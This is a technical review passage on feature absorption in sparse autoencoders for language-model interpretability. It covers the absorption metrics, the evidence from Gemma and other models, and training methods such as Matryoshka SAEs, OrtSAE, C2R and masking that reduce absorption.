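Latent 6510 in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, trained on layer 3 with 16k latents and an L0 of 59, looks like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score is 0.81. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so the latent's recall could be anywhere from about 68% to 100%.

Chanin and colleagues ran the SAE on a prompt containing several words that start with S. Latent 6510 fired on all of them except "short". The probe correctly classifies "short" as starting with S, and the model can spell it, so the first-letter information was present. Latent 1085 fired on this token instead. It responds to variants of "short", such as "SHORT", and anyone reading its top examples would label it "short" without thinking of spelling.

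The decoder column of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the similarity of latent 6510, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly. The amount of the probe direction that a latent adds to the reconstruction is its activation multiplied by this similarity. Latent 1085 therefore adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction on "short" as latent 6510 adds on other words.

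This doesn't yet show that the model uses what latent 1085 supplies. To test that, the researchers ran an ablation, which means setting a latent's activation to zero and measuring how the model's output changes. Their measure was the model's margin for the correct letter $y$ over the other 25:

$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g[l],$$

where $g[l]$ is the logit, or raw score, that the model gives to letter $l$. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back into the activation, so that any change in $m$ came from the ablated latent and not from the SAE's general inaccuracy.

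Setting latent 1085 to zero changed the margin by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. So the model depended on this one latent to identify S as the first letter of "short".

Latent 1085 probably also carries other information about the word, and the model might have been relying on that. In a second ablation, the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent before setting the rest to zero, and the large effect disappeared. The part of latent 1085 that the model uses for this task is therefore its component along "starts with S", as the toy model predicts for a child latent that has absorbed its parent.

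The two ablations make a convincing case for one word in one SAE. They can't show how common such words are.

### The absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" case into a four-step metric that a program can compute for every letter on any SAE.

1. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the latent that best predicts the letter, and add another whenever it raises the F1 score of the combined classifier by more than 0.03. If "starts with L" has split into capital and lower-case latents, both become main latents, and the split doesn't count as absorption.
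2. Collect the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires. If a letter has more than 200 of these, take a random 200.
3. For each token, estimate the effect on $m$ of setting each active latent to zero. The researchers used integrated gradients, an approximation that is faster than ablating the latents one by one.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.

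The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 S words, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of those misses pass both tests in the last step. The absorption rate is then 6%, although the main latents' recall on these words is 85%. The other 90 misses may have other causes, or may be absorption that the metric can't detect.

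The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at examples, but the results shouldn't depend much on the exact values. The similarity threshold mainly saves time by ruling out irrelevant latents before the slower ablation step. Most absorbing latents had similarities between 0.05 and 0.15, well above the threshold of 0.025. The researchers think any threshold from 0.5 to 3.0 for the gap between the two largest effects would work as well as 1.0.

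The absorption metric stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where it makes its prediction. Ablating a latent at the word's position then has almost no effect, so the metric would detect no absorption even if it were common. Chanin and colleagues believe absorption continues in the later layers.

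Even in the earlier layers, the metric probably undercounts absorption. It misses partial absorption, because a main latent that fires weakly still counts as firing. It also misses cases in which two or more latents share the parent's direction and none leads the others by 1.0. The undercount could be large, because Karvonen and colleagues later inspected SAEs by hand and found some in which most cases of absorption were partial, shared or both.

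The metric's probes depend only on the language model, so researchers who retrain an SAE on a fixed model can reuse the same 26 probes in every cycle. They still have to find the main latents again each time, because a new SAE may divide the letters among its latents differently. If the model changes, they also need new probes, and a change in the measured rate could then come from the probes.

### Wider and sparser SAEs absorb more

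Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, the absorption rate rose with width and sparsity, while layer made no obvious difference. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) later tested ReLU and TopK SAEs of three widths and also found that the average rate over the 26 letters rose with width and sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues extended the width test to Gemma Scope SAEs with a million latents, on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and found that absorption increased with width there too.

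Both trends fit the toy model, since a wider SAE has more child latents that can absorb the parent and a sparser one gains more from each absorption.

Using a narrow SAE with a high L0 does not solve the problem, because a high L0 lowers precision. The first-letter latents had high precision and low recall in the sparsest SAEs, and low precision and high recall in the densest. The average F1 score peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in later layers. No SAE matched the linear probes.

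These averages also hide large differences between letters. Rare letters such as Z had their best F1 scores at the lowest L0, while others had theirs at an L0 of around 30 to 50. The letters most affected by absorption varied widely from one SAE to another. A researcher who followed only one letter through retraining could therefore mistake an ordinary difference between SAEs for a trend.

### How SAEBench measures absorption

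SAEBench, the test suite by Karvonen and colleagues, revises the metric by dropping the ablation step, so it can be used at every layer. The revised metric counts a latent as absorbing based on the direction it adds to the reconstruction, without testing whether the model uses the latent.

The revised metric keeps the probes and the method of finding main latents. For each test token that the probe classifies correctly, let $p$ be the probe's direction and $x$ the model's activation. Each latent $i$ with activation $a_i$ and decoder column $d_i$ adds $a_i\,d_i \cdot p$ along the probe's direction. Write $M$ for the total from the main latents and $A$ for the total from other latents with a positive contribution. If $M$ falls short of $x \cdot p$, the amount in the original activation, the token's score is

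$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}.$$

Otherwise the score is zero. The SAE's overall score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. The formula allows for partial absorption, since the main latents can still supply some of the direction, and for shared absorption, since $A$ can include any number of latents.

The four tokens below, with made-up numbers, show how far the two metrics can diverge. For each token, the model's activation contains 10 units of the probe's direction.

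| Token | Main latents supply | Other latents supply | Original metric | SAEBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full absorption by one latent | 0 | 9 from one latent | 1 | 1.00 |
| Partial absorption | 3 | 6 from one latent | 0 | 0.67 |
| Shared absorption | 0 | 3 from each of three latents | 0 | 1.00 |
| Small overlaps | 9 | 0.1 from each of ten latents | 0 | 0.10 |
| Average | | | 25% | 69% |

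(The original metric depends on ablation effects, which the table takes to be proportional to what each latent supplies.)

Counting the small overlaps as absorption is a weakness of the revised metric. The main latents work as intended on that token, and the other ten only happen to point slightly in the same direction. The formula has settings for a minimum similarity to the probe and a minimum share of its direction, but SAEBench's published values are too loose to exclude anything. Some of the measured absorption may therefore be ordinary interference between latents.

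Other papers set these minimums differently. *AbsTopK* (2025) requires a similarity of at least 0.025 and a share of at least 0.4, which would give the small overlaps a score of zero. Two papers that cite the SAEBench metric can therefore report numbers that don't match. SAEBench also publishes one minus the absorption score, so higher is better, unlike with the absorption rate.

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) measured first-letter absorption in two ways in an existing SAE for the language model Mistral-7B. On average, 66.1% of a letter's direction came from other latents. But in only 17.0% of cases, all the main latents fell below the activation threshold while another latent took over. If someone used the first measure for one retraining cycle and the second for the next, absorption would seem to have dropped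 by about three quarters even if the SAE hadn't changed.

### What absorption costs in use

Absorption most directly harms detection. The first-letter results suggest that filling the gap in a latent's recall would take many more latents, because a latent like 1085 can restore only the variants of one word. When the researchers built classifiers from increasing numbers of latents, the second latent for "starts with L" raised the F1 score by about 0.08 because it covered the other half of a split. Each additional latent after that raised the score by less than 0.01.

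Absorption should also make circuits larger. A circuit is a set of latents or other components that together explain how the model performs a task. A circuit for naming first letters could include one latent for "starts with S", but with absorption it also needs a separate latent for each absorbed word, such as "short". Chanin and colleagues argue that the number of latents needed to explain a behaviour may be much larger than people expect, but they don't measure circuit sizes.

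Absorption should impair steering towards a concept less, because switching the parent latent on by hand bypasses its faulty encoder row and adds the right direction.

Setting latent 6510 to zero does not remove the "starts with S" direction from the word "short", because that latent is already at zero there and latent 1085 still supplies the direction. In discussing how to test SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues point out that steering a few important latents can change the model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many, but removing the concept completely requires finding all of them.

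In an editing experiment that combined removal and steering, Chanin and colleagues set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero, raised the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual level, and checked whether the model now named the new letter. The edit often worked with the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, but the averages combined words where it succeeded completely with words where it had no effect. It worked better with 16k latents than with 65k, and best at an L0 between 75 and 150.

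Absorption could explain both why some words resist editing and why the wider SAEs do worse, but the researchers don't attribute the results to it. They note only that the edits worked best with latents that were also better classifiers. Those latents could differ from the others in other ways too.

SAEBench measures incomplete removal more broadly, with a test called spurious correlation removal. In one version, Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely partly on gender. They set the 20 latents most closely tied to gender to zero and measured how much the classifier improved on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated. If the 20 latents had captured gender fully and nothing else, the classifier would have had to rely on profession alone.

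As the researchers increased the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000, this score fell for most types of SAE. This could be because 20 latents are a smaller fraction of a wider SAE, but most types still did worse when wider with sets of 5 to 500 latents. The result shows that wider SAEs make some concepts harder to remove. The researchers suggest that splitting or absorption is responsible. Splitting alone would be enough to spread gender over more than 20 latents, and the test can't distinguish the two, so it doesn't show how much absorption contributes.

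Dalili and Mahdavi's evidence on small sets of latents has a similar limit. They chose up to six latents that best detected a family of words, such as weekdays, and trained a classifier to predict from those latents which member of the family the text mentioned. Averaged over ten families, the best ordinary SAE reached 68.9%, while their own method, which makes groups of related directions switch on together, reached 86.2%. The comparison shows that six ordinary latents leave out a lot of information about a family's members, which matters to anyone who wants a short explanation. But they designed their method mainly to prevent splitting, so the gap doesn't measure absorption.

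### Whether absorption is a defect

Absorption doesn't destroy information. In the "short" case, the SAE's output still contains the "starts with S" direction, which comes from the decoder column of latent 1085. The SAE's training rewards this behavior because it reconstructs the model's activations with few latents.

The model can also use a parent's direction when it is part of a child's direction. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this in Pythia-160m, though their HiPACE study uses "absorption" in a different sense. When they added the shared direction of a word family to the activations at layer 6, the model's scores for the parent category rose. Adding a child's direction produced the same median shift.

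In the toy model, the parent can still be recovered from the reconstruction. The parent latent's decoder column still equals $f_0$, so its dot product with the reconstruction is 1 whenever the parent is present, whether or not the latent fires. This would work less well in a real model, because the decoder column of latent 6510 has a similarity of only about 0.6 with the probe and overlaps with many other features. The first-letter experiments don't test this method. It also uses the decoder column as a linear probe, so it doesn't detect the concept from the sparse list of active latents, which was the reason for training the SAE.

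Chanin and colleagues suggest that mapping which latents have absorbed which directions might reveal hierarchies in the model that nobody had thought to look for. Absorption is visible in the toy model because the encoder row and decoder column of each latent in the pair have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, compared with 1 for a clean latent.

The trace may be hard to find. Chanin and colleagues warn that the encoder and decoder can differ for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues found a median encoder-decoder similarity of 0.94 among the latents that responded most often to their word families at layer 6, so a typical latent there has little asymmetry to detect. A map made this way would also be incomplete, because an SAE absorbs some child features and not others.

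A deeper objection is that an SAE may have no correct answer to depart from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) dispute that SAEs can find a unique and complete list of a model's basic features. They moved latents between SAEs of different sizes, a technique they call stitching, and concluded that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. They also trained "meta-SAEs" on the decoder columns of other SAEs. These often broke a latent from a large SAE into a combination of latents from a smaller one, so the large SAE's latents weren't basic units either.

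Chanin and colleagues cite an example from earlier work on meta-SAEs that looks a lot like absorption. An "Einstein" latent broke down into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". One interpretation is that the Einstein latent has absorbed "starts with E". Another is that it is a reasonable unit for a person whose name happens to start with that letter, and that a dictionary that always represents the letter separately is just an alternative. If Leask and colleagues are right, we can't tell from the model's activations which of the two is correct.

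Chanin and colleagues call a latent interpretable if it behaves the way someone would expect from inspecting the cases on which it fires. Latent 6510 fails this test because it looks like a latent for words starting with S, and nothing in its top examples suggests that it doesn't fire on "short". A dictionary that merged every word with its first letter could pass, as long as each latent's examples showed how it behaved. The complaint about absorption therefore doesn't depend on there being one correct dictionary.

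Whether absorption is a defect depends on what the SAE is for. It doesn't harm reconstruction and may have little effect on steering. It is a defect when the SAE is used to detect or remove a concept, even if no dictionary is uniquely correct, because the user relies on the latent's apparent meaning. Leask and colleagues advise choosing an SAE's size to suit the task. That may be good advice in general, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption at both Gemma Scope widths they tested, so choosing between those widths changes the amount of absorption but does not eliminate it.

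### Beyond first letters

First letters are in some ways unusually prone to absorption. Each letter covers many words, a given word always starts with the same letter, and SAEs often learn latents for individual words. A concept such as deception has fuzzier boundaries, and its special cases may not always imply it. Absorption might be weaker for such concepts, since the toy model showed less of it when the child sometimes occurred without the parent.

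The task also works only if the model represents spelling well. Karvonen and colleagues saw quite different patterns on several of their tests, including absorption, when they switched from Gemma-2-2B to the much smaller Pythia-160M. They suspect that the smaller model represents the tested concepts, including spelling, more weakly.

Dalili and Mahdavi provide the most direct evidence that absorption isn't limited to spelling. They adapted the SAEBench metric to ten families of words (weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals) and applied it to SAEs for GPT-2 Small, using natural text instead of spelling prompts. On average, latents other than the main ones supplied 52.7% of the family's direction in TopK SAEs and 55.2% in BatchTopK SAEs.

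The size of these figures is less certain. The TopK figure had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points over three training runs, compared with 1.4 for BatchTopK, so a single TopK run is a poor guide to the typical level. Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that families such as weekdays and months don't have a single direction. In Mistral-7B, the months form a ring in a space of several dimensions. If several latents each cover part of such a ring, the metric could report absorption when the concept is split among them.

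*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that latents also stop firing in more ordinary text. When a prompt becomes more specific, for instance through an added adjective, some of the latents that fired on the original prompt no longer fire, even though the general description still applies. Absorption would explain this if a latent for the more specific phrase fired in place of the general one.

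But *Beyond a Bag of Features* found broadly similar trends in Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues designed to reduce absorption. If absorption were the main cause, those SAEs should have lost noticeably fewer latents. The paper therefore treats absorption as an incomplete explanation and suggests that some of the lost latents may take part in context-dependent computations that are hard to describe in words. For concepts without a spelling rule to check against, it is much harder to tell whether absorption kept a latent from activating than it is for latent 6510 on "short".

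## Matryoshka autoencoders and other training changes that reduce absorption

Absorption lowers the ordinary training loss, so longer training or more data won't remove it. Researchers have instead changed the loss or the text that produces the activations. Of these changes, the Matryoshka SAE has the largest measured effect. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) designed it to keep general latents intact as the dictionary grows, in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

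### Nested dictionaries

Like any other SAE, a Matryoshka SAE has one encoder, one decoder and one list of latents, but the order of the list matters. The researcher picks several cut-off points, and the loss measures how well the latents before each cut-off reconstruct the activation without the rest. Bussmann and colleagues used five cut-offs in their main experiment, at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

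1. The encoder computes all 65,536 latents and applies BatchTopK as usual.
2. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the first 2,048 latents alone. It then adds the next group's contribution to get a second reconstruction, and continues until it has used the whole dictionary.
3. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

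Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of cut-offs, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the usual small term that revives dead latents.

A latent in the first group contributes to all five reconstructions, while one in the last group contributes to only one. Broad, common concepts therefore tend to end up in the early groups, where they reduce the error of every reconstruction, and specific concepts in the later groups. In one Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents, an average of 32 were active per token, 22 of them from the first 2,304.

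Suppose the mammal latent is in the first group and the pig latent is in the last. If the mammal latent fails to fire on "pig", the full reconstruction is still good, because the pig latent supplies the mammal direction. But the four smaller reconstructions don't include the pig latent, so they are all missing the mammal direction and their errors go up.

The two-latent family from Chanin and colleagues' proof shows how strong this effect is. Put one cut-off after the parent's latent and another after both latents. When parent and child occur together, the parent's latent alone reconstructs $(1-\delta)f_0$, where $\delta$ is the degree of absorption. What remains is $\delta f_0 + f_1$, with squared length $1 + \delta^2$. If an L1 penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ applies at both cut-offs, the part of the loss that depends on $\delta$ is

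$$p_{11}\,(\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta),$$

which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$. The four-feature experiment used $\lambda = 3 \times 10^{-5}$, so the best solution would have practically no absorption. (The calculation keeps the parent's decoder column at exactly $f_0$. Real training doesn't, and this turns out to matter.)

The protection works only if a cut-off falls between the parent and the child. If both are among the first 2,048 latents, every reconstruction includes both, and the SAE gains as much from absorption as an ordinary SAE would. This is probably one reason Matryoshka SAEs still show some absorption. Bussmann and colleagues' results with other numbers of groups fit this explanation. Three groups gave more absorption than five, and ten gave slightly less. Ten groups also made the reconstructions and the automated interpretability scores significantly worse.

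### Matryoshka SAEs against BatchTopK

Bussmann and colleagues first looked at a small four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity also had separate latents for the two names, but its general latent still fired on both. The example is useful because the concept isn't a spelling rule.

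For the main comparison, they trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens. The ordinary SAEs came from SAEBench, and the Matryoshka SAEs used the same hyperparameters and saw the data in the same order. The results at an L0 of 40 were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Main latents per letter | 3 | 1 |
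| Variance explained by the reconstruction | 72% | 70% |

Some drop in reconstruction accuracy is expected, since an SAE that doesn't absorb needs more active latents to cover the same content. This seems to have little effect on the language model's predictions. When Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into Gemma, its prediction loss was about the same with either SAE at the larger L0s. The bigger drawback was training time, which increased by about 50% with five groups.

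The Matryoshka SAEs also did better on tasks other than spelling. In sparse probing, a classifier detects a concept from very few latents, here only the most relevant one. Across 35 such tasks, on subjects such as professions, sentiment and programming code, Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every sparsity level and all the other types at low L0. They were also considerably better at removing spurious correlations, such as the one between gender and profession.

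The scores of Matryoshka autoencoders mostly held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while the scores of other autoencoders often fell. Wider dictionaries usually have more absorption, so this is good evidence that the nested loss acts on the cause of absorption.

One test with known features showed no such advantage. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on models that play board games, where the positions of the pieces provide a list of correct features. Matryoshka SAEs matched these features about as well as other types at low L0, and slightly worse on a chess model at L0s above roughly 150. Bussmann and colleagues point out that this model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 is a large fraction of its capacity. That may explain the decline at high L0, but not the lack of a gain at low L0.

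### Feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* studies the blending of features that appeared in the tied SAEs, starting with a one-latent SAE trained on data with two features, a parent and a child. These occur at the same rates as in the four-feature model. The latent should represent only the parent, but it learned the parent plus a child component about a quarter as large, in both its encoder row and its decoder column.

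A short calculation gives the same answer. Without biases or an L1 penalty, and with a decoder column $d$ of length one, the best activation for an input $x$ is $d \cdot x$, and the error is $\lVert x \rVert^2 - (d \cdot x)^2$. If $d$ is exactly $f_0$, the SAE misses the whole child on 5% of inputs, for an average error of 0.05. The average error is lowest, at about 0.038, when $d$ contains 0.236 times as much of the child as of the parent.

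The drawback is that the latent wrongly adds about 0.22 of the child whenever the parent occurs alone. For example, a mammal latent with this fault would add a little of the "pig" feature whenever the SAE reconstructs an input about horses.

A higher sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case because the child never occurs without the parent, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often. For features that were merely correlated, *Feature Hedging* found the mixture at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1. For features that tended not to occur together, the latent learned a negative amount of the second feature, and raising the penalty made no difference. An SAE with two latents learned both features correctly in each of these correlated cases, so the shortage of latents caused the mixing.

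Hedging and absorption pull in opposite directions:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Source | sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Latents available | one for the parent, one for the child | one for both |
| Parent latent's encoder row | subtracts the child | adds some of the child |
| Parent latent's decoder column | correct | adds some of the child |
| Gets worse in | wider SAEs | narrower SAEs |

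*Feature Hedging* measures hedging in a language model, where the true features are unknown, by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. A copy without the extra latents trains on the same tokens. If an old latent's decoder column contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the column should lose that part. The "hedging degree" is how far the old latents' decoder columns differ between the two copies along the directions of the new latents, minus the same measurement for random directions. The measure uses the decoder because absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder column unchanged.

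On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree was far higher in SAEs with at most 4,096 latents than in wider ones, but it didn't reach zero even at 65,536 latents.

In one case, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets but also other files. The old latent looks like a parent that had included part of its child's direction.

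The first group of a Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct activations on its own, so it is in effect a narrow SAE. This requirement keeps its general latents firing on every case, but it also pushes them to mix in the specific features that only later groups can represent. The earlier calculation excluded this mixing by holding the parent's column at $f_0$.

### Trading one fault for the other

Hedging adds the child to the parent's encoder row and absorption subtracts it, so the two effects might cancel if they are balanced correctly. *Feature Hedging* tries this by giving each reconstruction error its own weight. Setting the weights on all the smaller reconstructions to 0 gives an ordinary SAE, and setting them to 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE.

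In a toy model with one parent feature and three equally common child features, the single inner level contained only the parent's latent. When the inner level's reconstruction loss had a weight of 0, the parent's encoder row subtracted all three child directions. When the inner level trained without any influence from the outer one, the row added all three. With a weight of 0.25, the row contained almost none of the child directions.

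A single weight balanced absorption and hedging less exactly when the children occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases. The best weight was about 0.17, which still left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common. Features in a real model surely vary at least this much in frequency, so one weight per level can't suit all of them.

The test on Gemma-2-2B used groups ending at 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, with $k = 40$. Each level's weight was a fixed multiple of the next level's, and the researchers trained ten SAEs for each multiple. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, kept absorption low and beat both the ordinary SAE and the standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing and splitting. It also did best on targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether zeroing the latents for one class harms only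 that class's classifier.

Spurious correlation removal improved with larger multiples instead. The researchers can't fully explain this, because that test and targeted probe perturbation are supposed to measure the same thing.

Bussmann and colleagues had also tried giving the smaller reconstructions less weight, using a different formula. Prediction loss improved to roughly the BatchTopK level, but absorption and spurious correlation removal got worse, so they kept equal weights. Equal weights are probably safer when a latent has to catch every case of a concept. Reducing the weight on smaller reconstructions makes more sense when the latent's direction also has to be accurate, as in steering.

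The evidence for this trade-off in language models is indirect. *Feature Hedging* measures hedging degree in ordinary SAEs, but for the Matryoshka SAEs it reports absorption and task scores instead. Less hedging could explain the better probing score at a multiple of 0.75, but so could other changes.

### Penalising similar decoder columns

Absorption also makes the parent's and child's decoder columns more similar. In the toy model, the child's column $f_0 + f_1$ has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent's column $f_0$, while in a clean SAE the two columns are orthogonal. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) trains a BatchTopK SAE with a penalty on this similarity.

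For each latent, the penalty takes the highest cosine similarity between its decoder column and any other column, and squares it. These squares are then averaged over all latents. An SAE with 65,536 latents has about two billion pairs of columns, so training randomly splits the latents into eight groups at each step and compares columns only within a group.

In the two-latent family, the squared similarity is $\delta^2/(1+\delta^2)$. It rises from 0 without absorption to 0.5 with full absorption, so the penalty discourages the absorption that the sparsity pressure encourages. But the penalty uses only the angle between columns, so it pushes two latents apart even when their features truly point in similar directions in the model. The children in Zhang and colleagues' toy data do so because they share a parent component.

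Korznikov and colleagues trained these SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 70, absorption was 65% lower than in ordinary SAEs. Composition, the merging of independent features such as "red" and "square" into one "red square" latent, was 15% lower. Spurious correlation removal improved by 6%, and performance on other tasks was about the same. The reconstructions explained slightly less variance than those of BatchTopK SAEs but about 2% more than those of Matryoshka SAEs.

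### Comparing activations across a batch

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *C2R* that absorption arises because ordinary sparsity rules apply to one token at a time. Their method, cross-sample consistency regularisation, adds a loss term that depends on how latents behave across a whole batch.

In a batch of 100 inputs at the toy model's rates, the parent occurs alone in 20 and together with the child in 5. Each latent's 100 activations form a vector whose length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

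| | One latent per feature | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all activations (L1) | 30 | 27.1 |
| Length of the parent latent's list | $\sqrt{25} = 5$ | $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$ |
| Length of the child latent's list | $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ | $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ |
| Sum of the two lengths | 7.24 | 7.63 |

L1 favours absorption, while the sum of lengths favours the clean solution. It doesn't favour the clean solution over every degree of absorption, though. Jin and colleagues show that the sum of lengths rises with absorption only when

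$$\delta \geq \frac{1}{\sqrt{A/B} + 1},$$

where $A$ is the sum of the parent's squared activations on inputs without the child, and $B$ is the sum of the child's own squared activations. In the example, $A/B = 4$ and the threshold is one third. At that point the sum of lengths is 7.07, lower than for either solution in the table. The lengths alone would therefore reduce severe absorption but encourage a mild amount.

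The threshold is lower in practice. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, absorbing pairs had a median $A/B$ ratio of about 82, which gives a threshold of about 0.10. About 88% of the 4,555 pairs tested were above their own threshold.

The full penalty also uses the decoder. For each latent $i$, it finds the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder column and multiplies the sum of their two lengths by the square of that similarity:

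$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C2R}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_{ij}^2\,\bigl(\lVert Z_i\rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j\rVert_2\bigr).$$

Here $k$ is the number of latents in the dictionary, $Z_i$ is latent $i$'s list of activations over the batch, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the similarity, with negative values set to zero. In the toy model, the clean columns have a similarity of 0, so the clean solution has no penalty and is again the best.

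C2R is similar to OrtSAE, but its penalty gives more weight to pairs of latents that fire often or strongly. It therefore puts less pressure on rare latents, which a uniform penalty might push away from a good direction before they have settled. Like OrtSAE, C2R may push apart distinct features that happen to point in similar directions, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge.

Removing the similarity factor from the penalty lowered absorption slightly, from 0.059 to 0.052, so the lengths do have an effect of their own. But the KL score also fell, from 0.963 to 0.844. This score measures how well the language model's predictions are preserved when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. A score of 1 means the predictions don't change, and 0 means the reconstruction is as bad as setting the activation to zero. Low absorption means little in an SAE that damages predictions this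 much, because the SAE may have lost many of its specific latents.

### The methods on one test

Absorption rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different training texts and sparsity levels. Jin and colleagues trained autoencoders with each method on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The absorption rates and KL scores below are averages over five runs.

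| | Absorption rate | KL score | Spurious correlation removal | Targeted probe perturbation | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.06% |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.9615 | 0.086 | 0.006 | 4.61% |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.9628 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.90% |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 | 0.117 | 0.037 | 0.10% |

Absorption was 57% lower with OrtSAE than with BatchTopK, 66% lower with C2R and 81% lower with the Matryoshka SAE. The OrtSAE result, which comes from a separate team, is reasonably close to the 65% reduction that Korznikov and colleagues reported at a different sparsity. The difference between OrtSAE and C2R is less certain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

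Jin and colleagues call C2R the best method on absorption when discussing these runs, but their results show a lower rate for the Matryoshka SAE, both here and in four of five further settings. The five covered another layer, other training data and two larger models. The exception was Qwen3-8B, where even BatchTopK had a rate of only 0.7%, so there was little absorption to remove. Elsewhere they acknowledge that Matryoshka SAEs absorb less and argue that this comes with worse reconstruction.

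That drawback looks small. The Matryoshka SAE's KL score is 0.0024 below BatchTopK's in the table, and at layer 20 of the same model it tied with C2R for the best score. Training time is a better reason to prefer OrtSAE and C2R. With the similarity check run only on every fifth step, OrtSAE adds less than 10% to training time and C2R adds slightly more, while the Matryoshka SAE's five nested reconstructions add about 50%.

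C2R's strength setting also limits how much it can reduce absorption. Jin and colleagues chose the highest value that left reconstruction intact. Doubling it lowered absorption from 0.059 to 0.043 in the runs that compared settings, but the KL score dropped to 0.952.

### Masking words in the training text

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) change the text rather than the SAE's loss. They replace a random 30% of tokens with "…" before the language model processes the text, then train the SAE on the resulting activations. They reason that absorption depends on features that often occur together, and that replacing tokens breaks up these patterns.

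The masking experiments used Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents, so the results show what masking adds to a method that already reduces absorption. The original absorption score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The table shows 100 minus that score, so lower is better.

| | L0 of 20 | L0 of 40 | L0 of 80 | L0 of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, no masking | 13.9 | 8.4 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
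| Pythia-160M, masking | 11.5 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no masking | 9.2 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, masking | 5.4 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

Masking helped at every sparsity level on Pythia. On Gemma it helped the two sparser SAEs and made the two denser ones slightly worse. The tables don't show how much results vary between training runs, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

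Reconstruction became slightly worse, with the variance explained falling from 72.2% to 71.3% on Pythia at an L0 of 20. Masking half the tokens reduced absorption a little more but lowered the variance explained to 69.5%. At the same L0, classifiers built on the latents scored about 1.5 points higher on Pythia and 2.4 points higher on Gemma when tested on data unlike their training data. Other task scores rose in some settings and fell in others.

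The proposed explanation doesn't fit first-letter absorption very well. Masking the words around "short" changes its context, but "short" always starts with S. The child still never occurs without the parent, which is enough to cause absorption in the toy model. Masking might work another way, for example by making feature strengths vary more between tokens, which led to partial absorption in the toy model. Narayanaswamy and colleagues don't test how it works.

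### Starting from a clean or an absorbing SAE

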